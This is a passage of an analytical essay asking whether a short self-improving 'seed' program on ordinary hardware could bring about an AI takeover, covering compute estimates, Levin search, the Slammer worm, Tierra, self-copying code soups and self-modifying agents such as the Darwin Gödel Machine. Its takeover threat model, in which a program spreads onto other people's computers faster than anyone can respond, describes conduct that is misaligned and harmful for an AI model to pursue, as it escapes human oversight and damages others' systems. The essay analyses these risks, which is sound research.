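One reader objected that a finite and legible learning algorithm can discover all these ways of thinking, since the human genome builds such an algorithm into the brain. The algorithm has many possible settings, such as how many examples of A and B followed by C it needs before it predicts C, and no choice is best in every environment. But the reader thinks this hardly matters. Nobody found the ideal settings for AlphaZero, and if those settings had let it learn from 20 million games instead of 40 million, training would have been only about 12 hours shorter.

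This is a good argument that people could understand why a short learner succeeds. Someone who understood AlphaZero's training code could reasonably expect it to become very good at Go. But they couldn't explain a particular move from the code alone, so the objection doesn't refute Kaarel's point about the learned system.

### Does the original design stay in charge?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose ideas Kaarel acknowledges as an important influence, doubts that a learner people can understand would stay in charge of whatever it learns. He argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves changes to parts of the mind that people would have considered fundamental. A lot of such change implies strong goal-directed forces acting on everything in the mind, which would include its original design.

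In an online exchange, he tested this on a program that reasons with Bayes's rule. It gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability and updates that probability when it sees data $d$:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Benson-Tilsen argues that "the agency you can write down is not the true agency". The rule looks like a stable core that people could understand, because it stays the same while the probabilities constantly change. But in a capable mind, the ideas that guide its predictions may not be in the variable that a programmer named "hypotheses". Benson-Tilsen compares this with human culture, which is not just another biological species.

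A person can understand a program completely and still not know what it is being used to do. Someone who understood a Python interpreter perfectly wouldn't know from that alone whether it was playing chess or printing invoices, even though the interpreter itself doesn't change while it runs a program.

The other person in the exchange doubted that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen said he had no idea what happens in the long run, but guessed that some things would eventually become stable. He was mainly claiming that the parts people now think of as core would be overturned, probably quite soon.

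He accepts that some constraints apply to every mind. The laws of probability always hold, and in practice nobody can know what is in a cupboard without looking. But other constraints can be looser than they seem. An image generator, for example, can reproduce a picture from much less data than an ordinary compressed file contains, because it already stores a lot of information about what pictures look like.

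Neither of them had evidence from a mind that can redesign itself freely. People are the nearest example, and their case suggests that an old part of a mind can survive without determining much of what the mind does. Kaarel points out that people can't yet alter many features of their brains' reward systems, but they can change what those systems reward by enrolling in a school.

### Degrees of opacity

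Even a small fixed part of a system can support reliable predictions if every output has to pass through it. Suppose a mathematical AI can announce a theorem only after a fixed program has checked the proof. Anyone who understands the checker knows that every announced theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the search that found it, but doesn't know which theorem will come next.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay similarly argued that an elegant and well-understood design could rule out particular failures, such as giving everything to a stranger who promises an astronomically large reward. The commenter added that understanding a system often just means knowing how it will kill you.

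In the discussion of Byrnes's dilemma, another participant thought that most people would accept an unreadable model of the world if they could read what the system values. A superintelligence would in any case know many things that people don't understand. Kaarel also says that the gap between specifying and understanding depends on what people want to do, and that there is no gap if they only want to print the specification.

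A better theory of learning might also make the results more predictable. One reply to Byrnes pointed out that it isn't clear why neural networks do well on examples they haven't seen. If people knew why, they might be able to predict from the code and the data what kind of solution training would find. They would still need the data, because the same hundred lines can train a network to recognize cats or to read X-rays. A seed that chose its own data from the internet would be harder to predict, because people would first have to predict what it would choose.

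Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone will ever understand a trained network. They say that many things that seemed impossible turned out to be possible, but also that researchers may want to look for a proof that such understanding is impossible. Their standard for understanding is high. They want a language in which people could write a powerful network directly, without training it.

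*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on what researchers have found inside neural networks, replies that people may be able to work out what a network's weights do even though nobody can write them by hand. Training resembles a compiler that turns data into weights. A compiled program also looks like meaningless numbers, but engineers who don't have its source code use a decompiler to recover some of its structure.

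Single weights are hard to interpret partly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons. Researchers can separate many of these overlapping concepts by studying the network's activity as it runs, then test an interpretation by changing that activity. When they strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, Anthropic's language model, it described itself as the bridge.

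The essay also describes an experiment in which a model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. The model correctly answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about reality. It uses the same kind of internal slot for both colours, with no label for whose view each one is. A separate mechanism, active when the model reads the question, selects between belief and reality. The experimenter could switch the answers in several families of models by changing only that mechanism. This is a small piece of behaviour, but the explanation correctly predicted what would happen when someone intervened.

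Such results count against the claim that trained networks must remain opaque. They don't make the training code more informative, because researchers got them by studying networks after training. Someone who wanted to understand a seed this way would have to let it run, stop it and examine what it had become. If it then kept changing, their explanation might soon be out of date.

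## Whether ordinary hardware is enough

A short seed could exist and still be useless on a desktop computer. That depends on the resources needed to find the program, train it until it is capable, and run the result. These steps can happen on different machines. A laboratory or a whole research community can find the program, and anyone who downloads a trained model doesn't have to train it. The desktop only has to run the result until the program can use other people's computers.

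### Searching for the program

If someone looked for a seed by testing every possible file in order of length, an absurdly fast tester running $10^{20}$ programs a second for the age of the universe, about $4.4\times10^{17}$ seconds, would test about $4\times10^{37}$ programs. Since $2^{125}\approx4\times10^{37}$, it would reach files of about 125 bits, or 16 bytes. It would not reach the 18-character Python program that prints a million sevens. Making the tester a million times faster would add only 20 bits. A desktop that tests a million programs a second for a year reaches files of about 45 bits, which is less than six characters.

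Many programs may work, and the search has to find only one. But if one program in $10^{100}$ works, the fast tester would still take about $10^{80}$ seconds to find one.

Plain enumeration also needs a rule for how long to run each program before giving up on it. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a solution, now called Levin search. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version for a computer that runs one program at a time.

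1. Choose a small budget of $t$ steps.
2. Run each program $p$ of up to $\log_2 t$ bits for at most $t\cdot2^{-\ell(p)}$ steps, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits.
3. Stop if one of them produces an answer that passes the check.
4. Otherwise double $t$ and start again.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the resulting bound for the version that runs all programs side by side. If $p$ takes $\text{time}(p)$ steps to solve the problem, including the check, the search takes at most

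$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot\text{time}(p)$$

Suppose a 20-bit program solves a problem in $10^{12}$ steps and a 40-bit program solves it in 1,000. The bound is about $10^{18}$ steps for the short program and about $10^{15}$ for the long one, so the search should find the longer program first. Adding one bit to a program's length raises the bound as much as doubling its running time does.

Hutter's guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, combines the two costs in a measure called Levin complexity:

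$$Kt(x)=\min_p\,\{\ell(p)+\log_2\text{time}(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

This measure removes the apparent advantage of the search program described earlier, which fits in a megabyte and finds a superintelligence of any size. If the shortest program that passes its test is a gigabyte long, the search must first try about $2^{8\text{ billion}}$ programs. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 8 billion, so counting the running time adds back all the bits the short description saved.

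Theorists call Levin search optimal because the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ stays the same however large the problem gets. For a seed of only 125 bytes, though, that factor is about $10^{301}$. Practical versions restrict the search to a limited space of programs. According to Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, such methods can be optimal within that space and lose very little speed. For example, if a programmer supplies a library of a thousand useful functions, there are about $2^{40}$ possible sequences of four, few enough for a desktop to search, but the programmer has already done most of the work by supplying the library.

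These figures are limits on blind search. People who write a program use what they know to rule out nearly all files without testing them. Training a neural network is also a guided search, because the method calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. Training routinely finds useful settings for 14 gigabytes of weights, although enumeration can't get past 16 bytes. The computation needed to find a seed therefore depends on how good the guidance is.

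### Repeating evolution

Evolution is the only search known to have produced human minds. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computation it would take to repeat that search. The estimate covers only nervous systems, since a programmer doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, that makes $10^{24}$ neurons. Allowing a factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to $10^{25}$.

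They then suppose that a computer simulates these $10^{25}$ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The computing power needed depends on how detailed each simulated neuron is. They estimate it at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers that a computer does each second. (Their inputs multiply to about $10^{34}$ at the lower end, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters in a range this wide.) Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card from 2022, does $8.3\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Even at $10^{31}$ FLOP/s, the simulation would need about $10^{17}$ of these cards for a year.

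A programmer could do better than evolution, in which mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring and much of the selection is for things like resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the lowest estimate fell by 10 orders of magnitude, the search would still need 12 million gaming cards, but if it fell by 25, almost any computer ever sold could run it. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. An abstract world of puzzles might be enough, or even better than a realistic one, but if the simulation had to reproduce nature down to its physics, it would need far more computation than is feasible.

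Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, thinks the amount of computation required explains why nobody evolves useful programs from scratch. He looked for an evolved program that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write, and found no example in the literature. One system, AI Programmer, took 5,700 generations to produce a program that prints "hi" followed by some random characters, and more than six million to produce one that prints "I love all humans".

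This is good evidence against the possibility of evolving a seed on a desktop by making random changes to code. It is weaker evidence about better-guided searches, such as ones where a language model suggests the changes.

### Running a finished mind

Running a mind takes much less computation than evolving one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asks what hardware an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann would need, about three years after the method for building it became widely known. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer bought in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

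His estimate starts from the brain, which has about $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds on average:

$$10^{14}\ \text{synapses}\times(0.1\text{ to }1)\ \text{signals per second}=10^{13}\text{ to }10^{14}\ \text{signals per second}$$

Byrnes allows one FLOP for each signal, which gives at most $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, about what the card can do. He adjusted these figures from a longer report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 FLOP per signal. Carlsmith's highest inputs give $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards.

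Byrnes thinks even $10^{14}$ is probably far too high, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or much more slowly by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. A perfectly faithful imitation of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, but rougher imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz machines, which were 120 times slower. Byrnes divides the figure by perhaps 100 to account for this, but admits he gives no justification for that number.

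Memory might be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model. He thought GPT-3 could shrink to 100 gigabytes and still hold a hundred times as much of that knowledge as any person. By those estimates, a person's knowledge of this kind would fit in one gigabyte, and the contents of the whole cortex in ten. The card can read ten gigabytes from its own memory a hundred times a second.

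In June 2024 Byrnes made two corrections. He raised his limit from ten gigabytes to 100 because Kim Peek reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take three gigabytes or considerably more. He also accepted that a learner may need much more storage than it fills with useful knowledge, since it could be tracking a huge number of unlikely ideas in case the evidence starts to favour one. He left his probabilities unchanged. A hundred gigabytes wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so much of it would have to stay in the computer's slower main memory. That might still work, since people often need a reminder before an old memory comes back, which suggests that most of what they know is idle at any moment.

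The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objects that $10^{14}$ operations in a brain are not the same as $10^{14}$ on a graphics card. The card reaches its rated speed only on dense arithmetic, which multiplies large, full tables of numbers. Brain connections are sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons are not connected. If these connections are stored as full tables, the card spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell put the dense equivalent of a brain at $10^{17}$ FLOP/s in his reply to Byrnes and at $10^{16}$ in his essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

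He also thinks the card would spend most of its time waiting for data. During training, it can fetch a number from memory once and use it on many examples, but a single mind thinking one thought at a time would reuse each number far less. If each operation needs one new byte, a brain needs $10^{14}$ bytes a second, and the card delivers $10^{12}$. By this count, one mind would need about a hundred cards. A computer engineer who also replied to Byrnes found memory even more limiting. He estimated that a brain would need 68 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, and 960 data-centre cards.

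Byrnes answers that both objections assume a copy of the brain's wiring. He suspects that the brain needs many synapses for a single piece of knowledge because each synapse has to do calculations as well as store information. As evidence that this doesn't save the brain any computation, he compares one thought with one step of GPT-3. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, it requires about $3\times10^{12}$ FLOP, while running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once requires about $3\times10^{11}$. Cannell considers the two figures equal within the uncertainty. He adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3, and he thinks its large, sparse network makes that possible.

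The answer seems to depend on this last point. If learning quickly from little experience requires a very large network, a mind that keeps learning won't fit on one gaming card. If it requires only a better method, Byrnes could easily be right. Language models that can hold a conversation already run on home computers with 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory, so the knowledge needed for conversation takes up less room than a count of synapses suggests. But those models don't keep learning from experience as a person does, and Byrnes himself thinks people's main advantage is working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do.

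### A home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky thinks far less hardware could be enough. In late 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed how much AI software could improve on fixed hardware. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably write a human-level mind that ran at human speed on a 286, a chip from 1982. He also said he "wouldn't be surprised" if human ingenuity eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

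Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to manage with so little stored knowledge. Someone else had pointed out that the chip is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of live video. A typical home computer in 1995 also had about 16 megabytes of memory or less, though its hard disk could hold much more.

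Yudkowsky argues that people can't infer how much computation an AI needs from how much a brain uses, because the two may do entirely different things with it. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain does $10^{13}$ operations a second and expected strong AI around 2010. Computers reached that speed about when Moravec expected, but strong AI didn't arrive. The example shows that matching the brain's speed isn't enough when nobody knows what program to run, but it doesn't show that a much slower machine would be enough with the right program.

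Chess gives the claim some support. A program with fewer than 50 million weights plays far better than any person, whereas a honeybee's brain has about a billion synapses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a mind designed for science might likewise need much less than a human brain. Cannell replies that a few simple rules describe a board game completely, so a large network has nothing extra to learn from it. Science presumably falls somewhere between a board game and the whole of human life in complexity, but nobody knows where.

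Yudkowsky also argues that a chip can do a billion operations per second in sequence, while neurons can do only about a hundred, so some tasks must be much more efficient on a chip. Cannell agrees that chips can work that way but says it wastes nearly all of their circuits, which is why AI programs do so much in parallel. His deeper objection is that evolution and human researchers arrived independently at similar neural networks, which makes a vastly better design unlikely. He compares AI with video games, where programmers soon got almost everything they could out of each new machine, and no one will ever run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari.

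The games comparison assumes that the goal stays the same. On a similar point, Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that making a fixed method faster often matters much less than switching to a different one. He and Cannell disagree about whether such a method exists, and the history of games can't show which of them is right.

### Training it on one card

The gap between the estimates is much wider for training. As of September 2025, the largest training run that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. If the brain does $10^{14}$ FLOP each second, it does $10^{23}$ in a person's first 32 years, or about $10^9$ seconds. The table shows how long one RTX 4090 would take to do these and other amounts of computation.

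| What the figure describes | Total FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning, at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s | $10^{23}$ | about 40 years |
| Training GPT-3 | $3\times10^{23}$ | about 115 years |
| Training a human-level AI, according to Cannell | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ | 380 to 38,000 years |
| Epoch AI's largest estimate as of September 2025 | $5\times10^{26}$ | about 190,000 years |
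| Training a brain-sized network by extrapolating from language models | $10^{29}$ | about 38 million years |

The last figure comes from numbers that Yudkowsky mentioned to Ngo but rejected. All the times assume that the card runs continuously at its rated speed and never runs short of memory. Less precise arithmetic could make the card several times faster.

Part of the gap arises because a larger language model needs proportionately more text to reach its best performance, as Boaz Barak explains in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. A model a hundred times as large therefore costs about a hundred times as much to run, but about 10,000 times as much to train. He estimated that a model with ten trillion weights, about fifty times as many as GPT-3, would cost $50 billion to train at 2022 prices.

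Relative to the computation needed to run them, people take much less computation to train than AI does. Raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of their work. For AI, Byrnes cites the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a different kind of learning algorithm. Another explanation is that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer.

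If Byrnes is right and someone finds that algorithm, one gaming card could train a mind from scratch in 20 to 40 years. That is too slow for a sudden takeover, but a few dozen cards might do it in a year or so if they could share the work efficiently. If training has to resemble that of today's largest language models, no private person can train a seed from scratch, and a short program on ordinary hardware would have to download a trained model or get computing power elsewhere. Cannell's range falls between these two cases, and even its lower end would require 380 cards running for a year.

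Limited hardware is an especially tight constraint on Kaarel's claim about a 1,000-line program, because he expects a fairly quick takeover with a laptop doing most of the computing. A laptop that does $10^{13}$ FLOP/s does about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP in a year, roughly 1/300 of the computation in a human lifetime of learning. Unless the program downloads a trained model, it has to learn with far less computation than a person does. Nobody has demonstrated a general learner like that, but nobody has shown that it is impossible either, especially for a program that can read.

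### How fast the software improves

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. During the conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited an OpenAI study that found the efficiency of training a network to recognize images had improved 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. More recent estimates for AI in general range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

One RTX 4090 does about $2.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP in a year, 190,000 times less than Epoch AI's figure. How long software improvements alone would take to close that gap depends heavily on how fast software improves.

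| Improvement each year | Years until one card could do the same training in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | about 23 |
| 3 times | about 11 |
| 60 times | about 3 |

There are good reasons not to trust these extrapolations very far. The rates describe progress on tasks that researchers already knew how to do, and an improvement that helps a huge training run may do little for a small one. Some savings also come from training small models on the output of large ones, which someone starting from nothing couldn't do. Progress has to stop somewhere, and Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree by many orders of magnitude about where. No one knows whether the largest run of 2025 is the right target either, since a seed might need less compute than that or much more.

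A more direct measurement would be to record every year what the best system can do when trained from scratch on one card for one year. Rapid improvement on unfamiliar problems would make a seed on ordinary hardware much more plausible. If scores on those problems levelled off while larger budgets kept producing better systems, that would favour Cannell.

A system that learned a broad range of skills from about as much experience as a child has would be even stronger evidence. If its training took $10^{23}$ FLOP or less, it would show that language models need enormous amounts of computation because of how people train them, and that intelligence in general does not require it. Evidence about the brain could also change the estimates. Byrnes's figure for running a mind would have to rise sharply if most synapses turned out to hold separate information needed for thinking.

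## How far self-copying and self-improving programs have gone

Nobody has yet started a takeover with a short program, but people have written short programs that set off processes that needed no further direction. Some of these programs only copied themselves. Others changed as they copied, and since 2025 a few have rewritten their own code using a large language model.

### A worm of 376 bytes

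Just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, a 376-byte program called Slammer began copying itself across the internet to machines that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected over 90% of the machines it could infect. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the real total was higher, because their monitors could not see every copy.

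Slammer chose addresses at random, and a worm that does this grows like an epidemic. If $a$ is the infected proportion of the vulnerable machines and $g$ is the initial growth rate, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = g\,a\,(1-a)$$

At first, nearly every vulnerable machine the worm finds is uninfected, so the number of copies grows exponentially. One machine becomes 75,000 in about 16 doublings, which take 2.3 minutes at 8.5 seconds each. Later, most of the vulnerable machines it finds already have a copy, so growth slows. Slammer's growth slowed even sooner than the formula predicts, because after about three minutes its copies were trying more than 55 million addresses a second and had used up so much of the network's capacity that they interfered with each other.

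Slammer contained no code for doing damage, but its traffic alone did a lot of damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failed cash machines and an emergency call centre whose data-entry terminals stopped working. Many sites began to block the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

This is good evidence for one step in the story of a seed. The previous section said that a desktop only has to run the program until it can use other people's computers, and Slammer, a tiny program, got onto tens of thousands of them before anyone responded. But it needed all those machines to have the same flaw, which a person had found and its author had written it to exploit. Every copy was identical, so none could find a second flaw when the vulnerable machines ran out. The author had also made mistakes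 in the arithmetic that picked addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and none could correct the mistakes.

The earlier Code Red worm was about ten times as long as Slammer and spread more slowly, with infections doubling every 37 minutes, but it infected more machines in total, over 359,000.

### Evolution from one ancestor

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a small world of self-copying programs whose copies could differ from the original. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he started it with a single program of 80 instructions. The program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory the same size, copies itself there and sets the copy running. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, which need five bits each, so the program takes up 400 bits, or 50 bytes. Of its 80 instructions, 48 only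 mark places in the code.

The copies shared a memory of about 60,000 instructions and took turns on a simulated processor. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Random bits flipped now and then, most often during copying. Ray rewarded no particular skill, so programs that copied themselves well became common.

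Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One flipped bit could make a program treat its middle as its end, so that its offspring was only 45 instructions long and had no copying routine. The offspring reproduced by running a neighbour's routine. Programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions then evolved a way round it. Other programs later began taking over a parasite's processor time and using it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction, and their descendants shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to pass control back to them. Cheats of 27 instructions then moved in between the neighbours and intercepted control as it passed. Ray designed none of these programs, which evolved over about a billion executed instructions.

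Evolution also made copying more efficient. The ancestor needed 839 steps to copy itself the first time, while the smallest descendant, with 22 instructions, needed 146, a 5.75-fold improvement in a few hours of running. In one long run, evolution produced a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use.

Ray measured progress by the length of the programs and the number of steps they took to copy, and by both measures it levelled off. When he favoured small programs, each run reached a minimum length and could get no lower, however long he left it. The minimum was 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others, so the others had got stuck at a worse solution. When he favoured neither large nor small programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, then suddenly jumped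 to between about 400 and 800. They were still not much beyond that range when the longest run ended, after 2.86 billion executed instructions. In one run that favoured large programs, lengths passed 23,000 instructions with no sign of stopping, but longer programs aren't necessarily more capable.

Tierra did keep producing programs of new lengths, which is a weaker kind of novelty. One run of 526 million instructions produced 366 different lengths, and another of 2.56 billion produced 1,180. On average, new lengths appeared about two-thirds as often per instruction in the longer run. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and the number of lengths doesn't show what the new programs could do. The behaviours Ray describes were all ways of copying, or of exploiting and resisting other copiers, and Tierra contained no other task for programs to get better at.

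The ancestor's 50 bytes also don't include the simulated environment it ran in. Ray designed Tierra's language for evolution, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. He also designed the simulated processor, the reaper and the rules for sharing memory. Under the standard set out earlier for counting an interpreter, these count toward the total, which could still easily be under a megabyte.

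### Copying programs from random code

Ray had to write the first copier himself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues at Google (2024) tested in *Computational Life* whether one would appear without anyone writing it. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, about eight megabytes in total. The language was an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for up to 8,192 steps, then split it again. Code and data occupied the same space, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other. As in Tierra, the programs were given no goal.

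Copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. In a version based on Forth, another simple language, a single byte could copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. A different Forth experiment usually produced lasting copiers after some 180 billion instructions, which took about a minute on eight processor threads, so ordinary hardware is enough.

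In some languages, random code never turned into a copier. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still no copier appeared, even after billions of executions. When they put in a handwritten copier, it often took over quickly, which suggests that copiers could spread but were very unlikely to arise by chance.

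Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that in most of their set-ups copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, a Google team that included two of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They used a better detector, which ran each candidate for five generations against fresh random bytes, repeated this in nine separate lines, and checked how many of the 64 bytes were preserved. This let them record when the first copier appeared, instead of waiting for one to take over. They also compared the soup with simply generating random programs.

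| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs rewriting one another | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

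Every program is 64 bytes long, so the value 64 makes it easier to start copying at the beginning of the neighbouring program. Because the soup changes only a few bytes at a time, the researchers also tried changing one byte in 200 per round. This still needed only 1.9 million programs with the best mix of bytes, but 950 million with uniformly random bytes, so much of the advantage came from people choosing which bytes to try.

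Copiers still needed interaction to spread, since a copier can overwrite only programs it interacts with, but interaction wasn't an especially good way to find copiers. The team also stopped the soup from combining pieces of code it had already assembled from smaller pieces. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Copiers therefore don't seem to need a long history of simpler parts to appear.

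These numbers make blind search look more promising than it did in the previous section. A desktop that tests a million programs a second can try every file of up to about 45 bits in a year, and these copiers are 512 bits long. But so many different 64-byte programs can copy themselves that the same desktop would find a copier in about half a minute by testing uniformly random ones. One in 29 million is about one in $2^{25}$, as if only 25 of the 512 bits had to be right. If programs that improve without limit were that common, a seed would be easy to find, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they are.

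Whether the soups kept inventing things after the takeover is harder to say. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tracked them with a measure they call high-order entropy. For a string $x$ of $n$ bytes, it is

$$H(x) - \frac{K(x)}{n}$$

Here $H(x)$ is the average number of bits needed to record each byte, given only how common each byte value is, and $K(x)$ is Kolmogorov complexity. Since no program can compute $K(x)$, they used the size of the compressed soup instead. Random bytes score about zero because they need eight bits each by either measure. The score jumps when a copier takes over.

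But a single program repeated 131,072 times can also produce a high score. If the program's 64 bytes are all different, $H(x)$ is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, the compressed soup takes almost no space, and the score is close to 6. A high score therefore shows that copying has taken over, but not that the programs keep gaining abilities. The researchers saw competing families of copiers replace each other, and on a two-dimensional grid several slightly different ones remained after 20,000 steps. Those are signs of continuing change, though all the programs they describe did little except copy.

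### Short scripts around large models

Tierra and the soups mutated programs at random. A language model trained on human code can suggest changes that are much more likely to work, and several recent systems use one in an evolutionary loop.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model work on programming tasks using a command line and a file editor. The name comes from an older theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving that the change helps.

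1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the SWE-bench scores measured on samples of the full set.

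| Tasks | Model inside the agent | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (swapped in afterwards) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini (swapped in afterwards) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The evolved agents could view a file by line numbers and replace a single piece of text, while the first agent had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. A good engineer would make the same sort of improvements, and they also helped when the agent used models it had not evolved with. The improvements transferred less evenly to new tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5%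 on SWE-bench, up from the first agent's 20.0%.

In one comparison version, the original agent designed all the changes. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents, as Good's intelligence explosion would require. A version without an archive, which always built on its latest agent, also did worse, because one bad change held back everything after it.

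The procedure that kept the archive and chose the parents stayed fixed during the run, as did the language model, which supplied nearly all the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say that the model's abilities limit the system, and they leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. Their best agent matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but not the best closed-source agents of the time.

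AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs for other problems, not its own code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of candidate programs, has a language model alter the better ones, and runs an evaluator on the results. The user normally writes the evaluator. The system has found new mathematical constructions, and researchers have used it to establish new results on how hard the travelling salesman problem is to solve approximately. Each problem has its own measure of success, so there is no single before-and-after score.

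AlphaEvolve depends on people for much of the work. A user has to state the problem and supply a first program, usually a naive one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out what to ask for, because they often discovered a problem's hidden constraints only after AlphaEvolve returned a solution that violated them. A seed would have to work out what to ask for without that help.

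The shortest of these scripts, and probably the best known, is *autoresearch*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026 (Karpathy, 2026). It lets a coding agent run experiments overnight. The agent works on one file, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. It changes something in the file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model has become better at predicting text it hasn't seen. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the training script is about 630 lines long and that agents found improvements to the model's design and settings over hundreds of unattended experiments. Karpathy's own description of the project doesn't include any scores.

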